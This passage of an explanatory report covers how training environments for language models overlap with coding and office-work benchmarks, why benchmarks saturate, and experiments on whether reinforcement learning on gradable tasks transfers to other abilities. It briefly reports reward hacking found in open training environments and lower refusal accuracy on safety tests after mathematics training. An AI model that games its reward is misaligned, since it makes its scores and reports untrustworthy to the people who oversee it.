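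Later teams automated more of the work. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) started from recorded code changes and had a language model write the missing issue descriptions. This gave them 8,135 tasks, or 4,578 after they removed every repository that SWE-bench also uses. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) planted bugs in working code and kept the bugs that made a test fail. The team, which included John Yang and Carlos Jimenez, the first two names on the SWE-bench paper, made 50,137 tasks for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one author's time. The money came to about 3 cents per task, but it covered written issues for only 10,000 of them. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents turn 6 million code changes into the 100,000 tasks of the Scale-SWE set, which uses the same two kinds of test as SWE-bench.

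Each team then trained a model of about 30 billion parameters and tested it on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training set | Successful attempts used | Model that made the attempts | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 491 | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.0% | 20.6% |
| R2E-Gym | 3,321 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.0% | 34.4% |
| SWE-smith | 5,016 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.8% | 40.2% |
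| Scale-SWE | 71,498 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22% | 64% |

These gains are large, and the training sets didn't leak test items, since all four teams left out the repositories in SWE-bench Verified. But none of the gains in the table came from reinforcement learning. The smaller model was trained to imitate a stronger model's attempts that had passed the tests. The gains therefore combine the effects of practicing tasks in the benchmark's form and of imitating a stronger model. To separate the two, somebody would have to train the same small model on the same number of attempts by the same strong model at a different kind of task.

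In a narrower comparison, Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on equal numbers of attempts at different kinds of bug. Training on bugs that undid a real developer's change, the kind most like SWE-bench, led to a score of 9.2%. Bugs that arose when a language model rewrote a function from its description led to 8.8%, and bugs from mechanical edits led to 8.6%. The differences between these three scores are within the margins of error of about 1.7 points. Only bugs that a language model had introduced on request led to a clearly lower score, 5.7%. So within bug fixing, a closer resemblance to the benchmark made little difference.

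Some developers have confirmed that they use such sets. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an initial pool of candidate tasks from the developers' own pipeline, commercial sellers and seven open collections, including SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and Scale-SWE. *GLM-5* (2026) reports over 10,000 environments built from real software issues in nine programming languages. *Avalon-M1* (2026) lists 147 environments, most of them made in-house, with about 2.2 million tasks. Its developers found problems with nearly all the open environments they tried, including reward hacking, incomplete instructions and missing reference solutions.

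The leading American laboratories don't publish their training mixes in this detail. They probably train on similar tasks, given what they order, but outsiders don't know what share of training these tasks make up or how many points they add to a score.

### One package for training and testing

The company Prime Intellect runs a public library where benchmarks and training environments come in the same format. *Environments Hub* (2025) announced the library in August 2025 as an open alternative to start-ups that sell only to a few large laboratories. By October it had more than 400 entries. In *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025), the company offered from $1,000 to over $5,000 for complex additions. These included copies of established benchmarks, and the copies had to reproduce the known scores of several models. The company was already using contributions to train and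 evaluate its own model, INTELLECT-3. According to *INTELLECT-3* (2025), an environment from the library can be used in training without changing the training code.

In the Sequoia Capital interview *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Will Brown of Prime Intellect named SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench as examples of environments. He described a benchmark as an environment "used for measuring performance but not training on".

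Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, from July 2026, takes this furthest. It offers about 365,000 tasks in 23 sets, all ready for both testing and training. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the 731 of SWE-Bench Pro appear in the same list as 83,519 from SWE-smith. For command-line work, the list includes the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 and about 13,800 from Terminal-Lego, a training set in the style of Terminal-Bench. Listing them together doesn't mean that anyone trains on the test items. Prime Intellect, for example, offers a shortened SWE-bench Verified for quick checks on a model. But even users who keep test items out of training will often train and test with the same type of task and grader.

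In *RL Environments at Scale*, Brown (2025) reports training a 4-billion-parameter model in WikiSearch, an environment for answering questions by searching Wikipedia. The model's score there rose from about 55% to 89%. Brown didn't specify whether the test questions were separate from the training questions. Even if they were, the model was tested in the same environment it trained in, so the score can't show whether it got better at searching anything else.

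Companies that build environments also publish benchmarks. Yang and colleagues introduced SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of 300 tasks in nine other programming languages, in the same paper as their training set. Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* describes a benchmark of very long programming tasks by the company Proximal. Prime Intellect helped design one of the tasks and wanted long tasks of this kind for both training and evaluation. The data company Surge, which sells environments to laboratories, runs a writing benchmark called Hemingway Bench. Professional writers grade it by comparing the models' texts without knowing which model wrote them, so the benchmark doesn't share a grader with the environments.

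Keeping a benchmark secret only partly protects it from models being trained on similar tasks. Burnham pointed out on the podcast that a model may improve on a hidden benchmark because the laboratory happened to buy an environment that closely resembles it. The laboratory wouldn't have cheated, and it might never learn of the resemblance.

### When scores reach the ceiling

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, lasted about two years before the best models had nearly exhausted it. Many newer benchmarks last only months. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the recipe behind GPQA and its relatives is obsolete. Those benchmarks had text-only tasks, experts could finish the tasks within hours, grading was easy, and human experts did better than AI. Epoch suggests that benchmark makers give up at least one of these features:

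- Text only: add images. Epoch's staff photographed the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. In May 2026 the best models got about 40% right.
- Short tasks: use long runs of a card game, or ask for a C compiler as efficient as the ones programmers commonly use.
- Human superiority: set tasks that nobody has managed. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* consists of unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check. PostTrainBench measures how well an AI system can train another model, and its scores can keep rising past the human baseline.
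- Easy grading: submit the work to people who already judge such work, for instance at a scientific conference, a law review or a short-story contest.

Only the last of these does not use an automatic grader. With images, longer tasks or unsolved problems, a laboratory can still build a similar environment and train on it, so the cycle of testing, training and replacement can continue. Such training does little harm in the case of the open problems, as with AlphaEvolve, but it matters for the furniture test, which is interesting mainly as a sign of broader visual ability.

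Benchmarks with longer tasks may also soon become too easy. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, has been developing MirrorCode, in which a model must rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The programs range from a few lines of code to very large projects, and a grader can check the rebuilt program by comparing its outputs with the original's. Adamczewski said on Epoch AI's podcast that models could do many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out.

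Benchmark makers are reluctant to give up automatic grading because it is fast as well as cheap. Burnham gave the example of an interesting model from a little-known Chinese company. Epoch can test it at once with an automatic grader, but assembling a panel of experts takes time. Adamczewski added that human grading used to be impractical for benchmarks with a thousand items. It is becoming more realistic as benchmarks include fewer items and each attempt gets larger, since a judge's fee matters less when one attempt costs tens of thousands of dollars in computing.

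An existing institution can also do the judging, as when official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI systems' proofs by the same criteria as students' proofs. This went smoothly because the Olympiad had spent decades refining its marking. Most office work has no such public procedure, but OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance jobs, use paid human graders.

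Good tasks are expensive to create, even before the cost of grading. In *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, Heiner (2026) estimated the cost of a coding benchmark with 1,000 tasks that each take an engineer 60 hours to create. At $250 an hour, the benchmark would cost $15 million, plus $5 million a year to replace a third of the tasks. Heiner works for Surge, which sells expert labour, but these costs explain some common shortcuts. Reusing public data risks contamination, using few tasks makes scores noisy, and hiring cheaper workers may mean they lack the necessary expertise.

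Many replacement benchmarks are repaired versions of existing ones. According to *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0 both came out in 2026, and version 4.0 dropped 8 tasks and fixed 19. SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had stopped recommending because of faulty tasks, also has a second version. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) lists it with the subtitle "A Cleaner, Harder-to-Game Coding Benchmark".

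### If office work becomes gradable

The spread of environments could also weaken the thesis, because graders now exist for work that had none a few years ago. GLM-5's developers, for example, built an environment for making slides that checks the slides' layout. Avalon-M1's developers included office tasks in its training to improve generalisation. Some environments for this kind of work use a language model to mark the result against a written rubric. If laboratories can eventually grade and train on most desk work, less of it will be neglected.

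The inflation formula illustrates the effect. In the earlier example, 30% of work was gradable, with a true gain of 40 points there and 10 points elsewhere, so the domain gap added 0.7 × 30 = 21 points of inflation. If the gradable share rises to 50% and the two gains stay the same, the domain gap adds 0.5 × 30 = 15 points. The reduction is smaller if the newly gradable tasks were already improving faster than the rest. If they had been gaining 20 points, for example, the average gain on the remaining work would be 6 points instead of 10, and the domain gap would add 0.5 × 34 = 17 points.

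New graders may also be worse than the old ones. In the same example, a grader gap that grew from 10 to 14 points would cancel the improvement from 21 to 17. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many copies of websites are too buggy to be useful. Poor graders can also hide progress. In one task from AutomationBench, a benchmark of office workflows by the software company Zapier, the grader accepts a phone number in only one format. Heiner said that Anthropic's Claude Fable got the task right 80% of the time but received credit for only 20%.

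AutomationBench already extends the loop between benchmarks and training beyond mathematics and code. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* advertises that Zapier can go from benchmark to training run with one command. Prime Intellect and the chipmaker NVIDIA also built 2,500 office tasks with checked solutions and trained NVIDIA's model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL on such work. About 11 hours of training with GRPO raised its score on the public part of AutomationBench-AA from 34.0% to 57.7%. A test on tasks unlike the ones in training is needed to show whether the model also became better at the office work people actually give it or mainly at AutomationBench. The share of work that can be graded automatically has grown in the first case, while in the second another benchmark has joined the loop.

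## Experiments on whether training on gradable tasks improves other abilities

Measuring transfer requires training a model on one kind of task, keeping other conditions fixed, and testing it on different kinds. The results indicate how large the domain gap is likely to be.

### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

A model trained on mathematics usually differs from one trained on conversation in both its prompts and its reward, so a simple comparison can't tell which of them matters. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied them separately. Every main run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter "base" model, which has learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant. Every run used 5,000 prompts and the same reinforcement-learning algorithm (PPO, from which GRPO descends). Two things varied:

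- Prompts: competition mathematics, web questions with reference answers (mostly science and engineering, with some business and history), or ordinary chat requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project.
- Reward: a verifier that compared the final answer with the reference, or a reward model that had learned from human preferences and scored the whole reply without seeing a reference answer.

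Yin and colleagues then gave all the models the same tests. MATH500 has 500 competition math problems and HumanEval has 164 short programming tasks, and programs grade both. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model judges whether the tested model's answers to 805 everyday requests are better than GPT-4 Turbo's. The score is the percentage of wins for the tested model, adjusted for answer length. Arena-Hard is a similar test with 500 requests.

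| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
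| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the model's AlpacaEval score by 25.6 points, although that training included no conversation. Training on chat prompts with a reward model raised it by 56.9 points. Mathematics training produced 45% as much improvement as chat training on AlpacaEval and 71% as much on Arena-Hard. Training on gradable tasks therefore improved conversation, but less than training on conversation did.

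Adding more gradable questions doesn't seem to help. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained with a verifier on 230,000 web questions, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. Yin and colleagues' chat-trained models scored 34.8 with 1,000 prompts, 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000, although the runs with more prompts also lasted longer.

Changing the reward alone doesn't help much either. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval with the mathematics prompts and 12.7 with the web questions. The gain was probably larger on the web questions because correct answers to them can differ more in quality. To improve conversation, a laboratory apparently needs both suitable prompts and a reward that depends on more than the final answer.

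More surprisingly, the chat run did about as well as the mathematics run on mathematics and code, scoring 79.2 on MATH500 and 82.3 on HumanEval. Its training included no check of whether answers were correct, and only 4.4% of its prompts, or about 220, concerned mathematics or statistics. Another 24% concerned technology and computing, which may have helped with code. Models can therefore improve at gradable tasks without a verifier, and a higher score on a mathematics benchmark doesn't prove that a laboratory trained on similar problems.

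This result also seems to count against verifier's law, but the training was short. Each run used about 61,000 attempts, compared with 5.3 million for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, so both methods may mostly have brought out what the base model could already do. On three years of AIME problems, the verifier run scored 14.3% and the chat run scored 11.7%. When Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the chat run scored higher, 15.7% to 13.5%. Neither result is much evidence about which reward would work better with a hundred times as much training.

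### Learning to answer at all

Part of the gain in conversation probably comes from learning to finish replies rather than from learning mathematics. Base models often fail to produce a usable answer. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of Qwen3-4B-Base's replies ran until they hit the length limit, compared with 3.2% after mathematics training. Almost any training that rewards finished answers would fix this problem.

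The same problem affects code. The 8-billion-parameter base model often wrote the characters for a line break instead of an actual line break, so its programs didn't run. Repairing these answers raised its score on the programming benchmark MBPP from 9.8% to 43.1% without any training. Yin and colleagues made this repair for all models, but other formatting habits may still have lowered the base models' scores. Formatting matters less on MATH500, where pure formatting errors accounted for only 1.8% of problems before training. Mathematics training cut reasoning errors there from 26.6% to 19.6% of problems.

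A better test of transfer starts from a model that can already hold a conversation. Yin and colleagues repeated four of the runs with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score from 20.8 to 23.3, while training on chat prompts with a reward model raised it to 35.1. The gain from mathematics was therefore 17% of the gain from chat prompts, compared with 45% in the earlier runs. On Arena-Hard, it was 6%, compared with 71%.

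This large drop suggests that much of the transfer in the Qwen runs was learning to give a proper answer. However, Llama hardly improved at mathematics either. Its MATH500 score rose from 43.6 to 46.8, or 16 problems, so there was little new skill to transfer.

Another weakness is that no humans judged the conversations. Yin and colleagues' main judge was Qwen2-72B-Instruct. When they replaced it with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the AlpacaEval scores fell to 8.9 for the mathematics run and 21.9 for the chat run. The chat run still scored higher, but its lead shrank from 31 points to 13. The model from the chat run also wrote longer answers, though it still led by about 14 points on Arena-Hard after an adjustment for length and formatting.

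These checks don't rule out that the reward model and the judges share preferences that human readers don't have. If they do, part of the chat run's lead is something like a grader gap, and mathematics training produces a larger share of the real improvement than the scores suggest.

Evidence on creative writing agrees with the chat results but is less controlled. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to reason at length before answering ordinary requests, with a reward model scoring the answers. These models beat mathematics-trained models of similar size by 10 to 25 points, averaged over three chat tests and one creative-writing test. But the mathematics models were existing ones trained with their own methods, so the two groups differed in more than their prompts and reward.

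Their matched runs show that long reasoning isn't itself the obstacle. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 44.0 on the chat tests when it learned to reason before answering, and 35.8 after the same training without reasoning. Its creative writing scores differed little, at 84.3 with reasoning and 83.6 without. In a run that started from the base version of Llama, reasoning lowered the writing score from 84.2 to 80.9.

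### The same mathematics problems, different results

The best-known evidence for broad transfer comes from *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested more than 20 open reasoning models. Those trained with reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some.

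They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base in both ways on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. One run used reinforcement learning (GRPO) with a reward for correct answers. In two others, the model learned to imitate correct solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, either with long reasoning or without. Reinforcement learning raised the average on four mathematics tests from 27.7 to 53.8. It also raised the average on four "non-reasoning" tests, which covered tasks such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage, from 45.7 to 53.2. Imitation lowered the "non-reasoning" average to 21.1 with long reasoning and 29.0 without.

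The advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation is large, but the gain outside mathematics is less general than the average suggests. Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with a "Transferability Index". They divide the gain on each test by the base model's score, then average these relative gains within each group of tests. The index is the average for the other group divided by the average for mathematics, times 100. It was 29.3 for the non-reasoning tests. One of the four, CoQA, accounts for 88% of that figure, because its score rose from a very low 10.0 to 28.2. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5.

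A later experiment used the same mathematics collection and the same base model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that already follows instructions, on 48,000 of these problems. The table shows scores before and after reinforcement learning:

| Test | Qwen (Huan and colleagues) | Qwen (Cheng, Huang and colleagues) | Gemma (Cheng, Huang and colleagues) |
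|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 → 74.0 | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up facts) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

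On the planning test, both teams' trained Qwen models scored about 65, but the untrained model scored 10.7 in one study and 54.3 in the other, so the gain from training was 55 points in the first and 12 in the second. The two teams presumably prompted the untrained model or read its answers differently. If so, more than 40 points of the apparent transfer in the first study come from the testing procedure.

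The results on IFEval and HaluEval are more troubling, because the two teams' models started with similar scores and then moved in opposite directions. Huan and colleagues found small gains in following instructions and spotting made-up facts, while Cheng, Huang and colleagues found losses of 6 to 7 points. The training runs differed, with one model reaching 55.7% on the 2024 AIME and the other only 33.1%. Neither paper isolates which training setting caused the opposite results, so it is too early to say whether mathematics training helps or harms factual accuracy.

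Results also differ between models. After Qwen and Gemma were trained on the same problems, Qwen's score on a tool-use test fell from 30.9 to 22.7, while Gemma's rose from 43.3 to 52.6.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues suggest that training changes which approaches a model tries. They compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after mathematics training, with 16 answers per question each time. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model's answers used three approaches, while all 16 of the trained model's answers used binary search.

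In their mathematical model, the policy first picks a strategy and then carries it out. With a single training task, the probability of a strategy on a new task is proportional to

(its old probability on the new task) × (its new probability on the training task / its old probability there)^c

where *c* measures how similar the two tasks look to the model. Suppose the model used strategies A and B equally often on both tasks, and training on one task raised A to 90% there. The ratios are 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B. If *c* is 0.5, their square roots are in the proportion 3 to 1, so the model now uses A 75% of the time on the new task. If the new task needs A, success rises from 50% to as much as 75%. If it needs B, success falls to 25% at best.

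This would explain how the same training can help one model or task and harm another. But the explanation fits almost any result after the fact. To predict whether training will help or harm performance on a new task, researchers would have to know beforehand which strategies the task needs and how similar it looks to the training problems.

### Law, medicine and logic puzzles

The experiments so far provide little evidence about professional work. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) included benchmarks in law, medicine and finance. They first compared 18 open models with the same models before reinforcement learning. On average, scores rose by 2.87 points in the domains of the training data and fell by 3.19 points in other domains.

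The average loss depends on three models that lost between 23 and 28 points outside their training domains. The other 15 gained 1.3 points on average. Still, 12 of the 18 models got worse outside their training domains, though often only slightly.

In a controlled comparison, Hu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive" subjects, using 40,000 problems for each. Mathematics training raised mathematics scores by 3.1 points and lowered the average score in other domains by 1.8. It raised code scores, but both mathematics training and code training lowered scores on the professional and factual tests. The gap between trained and untrained domains grew during training and levelled off after about one pass through the data.

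These results look much worse than those of Huan and colleagues, and the starting model is a likely reason. Hu and colleagues began with a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which had already learned to reason and answer by imitating a stronger model, so the easy gains from learning to answer were gone. When they began with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct instead, mathematics training added 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere, so training on mathematics can either help or hurt performance in other areas.

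A very small model may also know too little law or medicine for better reasoning to help. The training run on knowledge-intensive questions supports this, because it improved mathematics scores but lowered scores on knowledge-intensive tests. A larger model with more knowledge might gain more, but in Hu and colleagues' first study, larger models didn't transfer their gains to other domains any better than smaller ones.

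Even when two domains are both gradable, training in one doesn't always help much in the other. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built GURU, a collection of 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, program simulation and tables. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each domain separately, and on all 18,000 together. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved after training in other domains. Performance in logic, simulation and tables improved much less unless the model was trained on those domains directly. Models trained on all six domains did about as well in each one as models trained on that domain alone.

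Cheng, Hao and colleagues think the base models' pretraining text contained far more mathematics, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning brought out those skills. This is a hypothesis, since the models' developers haven't published the text. It would also explain why chat prompts raised the MATH500 score in Yin and colleagues' experiment. If it is right, gains in mathematics are a poor sign of broad progress, because mathematics improves easily whatever the training task.

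Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, a mathematics-focused model from another team, had a clearly jagged capability profile, doing very well on some tasks but poorly on others that people find no harder. It scored 47.5% on the 2024 AIME but 0.5% on zebra puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house. GURU-32B, which was trained in a longer run on the full collection, including such puzzles, scored 34.9% on the AIME and 45.2% on the puzzles.

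Training on all six domains didn't clearly improve performance outside them. On IFEval, GURU-32B scored 55.5, while two mathematics-focused models of the same size scored 55.3 and 38.3. IFEval is also a gradable test, so this comparison can't show whether broader training helps with work that needs human judgment. In the single-domain experiments, Cheng, Hao and colleagues chose the version of each model that did best on average across their test tasks. Those tests therefore weren't fully held out, and the results probably overstate transfer a little.

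### What models can lose

Training on gradable tasks can also make a model worse at other things. In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen's accuracy in deciding when to refuse harmful requests fell from 29.4% to 21.0% on one safety test and from 74.0% to 66.3% on another. Gemma lost less than 2 points on each. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the mathematics data reduced Qwen's losses on both safety tests but lowered its IFEval score further, from 59.6 to 56.7.

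Training on harder problems can also hurt performance on other tasks. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on either a full range of mathematics problems or mostly hard ones. The model trained on mostly hard problems scored higher on the 2024 AIME (21.7% versus 15.8%) but lower on the coding benchmark HumanEval (73.1% versus 82.3%), where its accuracy collapsed about 100 steps into training. Laboratories want to train on problems near the limit of their models' ability, so this trade-off may arise in practice, though a laboratory that also trains on code would probably notice it.

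The order of training matters too. Yin and colleagues trained their chat-trained model further on mathematics with a verifier. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, although its Arena-Hard score rose slightly. Further training on the more varied web questions lowered the AlpacaEval score by only 0.8 points.

Some losses, such as worse calibration, occur within mathematics itself, but a benchmark that counts correct answers doesn't measure them. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't encourage this, because a confident mistake gets the same reward as a hesitant one. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO training of Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems improved accuracy but raised a measure of calibration error on the 2024 AIME from 0.312 to 0.362. When the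 model does make a mistake, people who rely on its confidence to decide which answers to check would be worse off.

Models that also process images show a similar pattern. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) compares such models before and after training for reasoning. The reasoning versions were often worse at perception and less robust. The comparison uses existing models, some of which learned from worked examples instead of rewards, so the losses may not come from automatic graders alone.

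These losses aren't inevitable. When Yin and colleagues trained on half mathematics and half chat prompts, the model kept the mathematics gains and most of the conversation gains. Large laboratories mix many kinds of data, so a loss seen in a single-domain experiment may never appear in a finished product.

### Transfer between office work and coding

Most of these experiments used small models and short questions. Experiments with agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, have found more consistent gains. These tasks are also closer to what labs now buy.

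Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion parameters, on 363 office tasks. The tasks involved spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsers, and programs graded the results. None involved software engineering. The trained model nevertheless improved on two coding benchmarks:

- Office tasks kept back from training: 10.0% to 27.5%
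- Toolathlon (long tasks across many applications): 22.2% to 31.8%
- τ²-Bench (customer service with tools): 54.8% to 60.1%
- SWE-Bench Pro: 20.5% to 26.3%
- Terminal-Bench 2: 44.9% to 47.7%

The gain on Terminal-Bench 2 amounts to two or three of its 89 tasks and could be chance. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro amounts to about 42 of 731 tasks and is harder to attribute to chance, though it comes from a single training run.

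A companion paper, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), attributes the improvement to better working habits: choosing the right goal, keeping track of the situation, remembering the overall aim and checking the result. Some measurements fit this account. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of runs in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112. These habits could plausibly also help with ungraded work.

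But before reinforcement learning, the model imitated 3,000 highly rated attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, and it may have picked up its habits from those attempts rather than from the graders. Mehta and colleagues didn't test the two stages separately.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* removes this doubt by using reinforcement learning alone. The team trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 coding tasks, and it improved on all six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20.0 points. Four of the benchmarks came out after the team had collected its tasks, so leaked test items can't explain the gains on those four. The largest gain was on SWE-Marathon, which tests building complete software systems, but that benchmark has only 20 tasks, of which the model solved one before training and five after. All six benchmarks test coding or command-line work,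 so the experiment shows transfer to harder and longer tasks but doesn't test transfer to other kinds of work.

The training environment may affect how well skills transfer. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) reports that training in a simulated company raised a model's Toolathlon score from 18.8% to 25.6%. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that agents' skills transfer better when the training environment shows them more information and requires more complex planning. One of its experiments added small amounts of irrelevant material to what the agent saw during training, and performance in other domains improved. If this holds for larger models, laboratories could improve transfer by adding such material to gradable environments, without having to grade more kinds of work.

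Both experiments on transfer to coding benchmarks come from Surge, which benefits when buyers believe its training tasks have broad effects. More importantly, programs grade the benchmarks in both experiments. The results show that practice in one gradable domain can improve performance in another, but the formula for inflation requires the gain on work that programs can't grade. Surge's Hemingway Bench, which human writers grade, would be a suitable test, but neither paper includes a score on it.

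## Experiments on what a higher score after training means

The transfer experiments did not test whether each score reflected skill. A model's score can rise after training even if the model has gained no skill. It may have learned the expected answer format, recalled test questions from its pretraining text or had a lucky run. Researchers have examined these explanations mostly with small open models and mathematics problems.

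### Training on the test itself

Many benchmarks have a training split, which anyone may train on, and a test split for scoring. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, checked whether this separation still matters. They trained one copy of a model on the training split and another copy, the "oracle", directly on the test split, then scored both on the test split. Their Oracle Performance Gap (OPG) is the oracle's lead as a share of its own score:

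OPG = (oracle's score − other copy's score) / oracle's score

If the oracle scores 80 and the other copy 60, the OPG is 25%. Chen and colleagues used GRPO on two models that already followed instructions, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The larger one scored as follows:

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training split | Trained on test split | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05% |
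| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler (competition mathematics) | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.66% |
| HeadQA (Spanish medical exams) | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.53% |

The gap also stayed below 2% with the smaller model, with a Llama model, with another reinforcement-learning algorithm and on three more question-answering benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the test questions are too similar to the training questions to measure generalisation. But the OPG would also be near zero if the model had learned a general skill from the training questions, because it would then do equally well on questions it had never seen.

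It may also be near zero because reinforcement learning is a poor way to memorise answers. The reward indicates whether an attempt was right but doesn't reveal the answer. On MATH, training on the test questions raised the larger model's score by only 5 points and the smaller one's by 2, so the oracle's advantage could only be small. HeadQA is more informative, since the larger model gained 23 points with either split. The larger model scored slightly lower than the smaller one before training, so some of that gain may come from learning the answer format.

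The OPG roughly measures one kind of exposure gain. In these runs, practising on the actual test questions instead of similar ones added at most about a point. Exposure during pretraining could matter more, because a model may then read the questions together with their solutions.

To find out how general the learned skill was, Chen and colleagues trained two models on 2,000 closely related mathematics problems and tested them on five groups of 80 problems, each less similar to the training set than the last. The larger model scored 7.25, 6.5, 5 and 1.25 points higher than its untrained version on the first four groups and 2.5 points lower on the last. The smaller model went from 2.25 points higher on the first group to 3.75 points lower on the last. The losses on the least similar problems amount to two or three problems out of 80 and could be chance, but the steady decline across the groups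 in both models is less likely to be. A laboratory's training set would be much more varied than this one.

Chen and colleagues also trained models on problems of a single difficulty level. The smaller model's score on the hardest problems rose from 22.5% to 47.5% after training on hard problems, but only to 32.5% after training on the easiest. The larger model's score barely changed in either case. They chose the version of each model that did best on this same test, so the test wasn't held out.

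Their last test changed mathematical rules. In one problem, the number of divisors was found by adding certain numbers instead of multiplying them, which gives 5 for the number 12. The model used the normal rule and answered 6. The larger model solved 41.2% of such problems, compared with 74.8% of ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues see this as recitation instead of reasoning, but they didn't give the altered problems to the untrained model, so the result can't show whether reinforcement learning caused the weakness.

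### Lucky runs

Models choose words partly at random, so the same model gets different scores on the same test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, April 2025) measured this by running nine models 20 times each with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Scores on the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems worth 3.3 points each, varied by up to 15 points between seeds. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, also moved scores by up to 15 points, and using a different computer cluster moved them by up to 8.

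Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under one procedure, averaging ten runs on each AIME. The developers of the OpenRS models had reported gains of 10–15 points from reinforcement learning. In the retest, these models scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 28.7% for the model they were trained from, a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Most other models trained from it showed no significant gain either, though DeepScaleR did. Reinforcement learning on base models produced clearer gains, though these were usually smaller than the gains from Qwen's own instruction training.

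Later studies have repeated the training as well as the test, since training also involves chance. The results vary:

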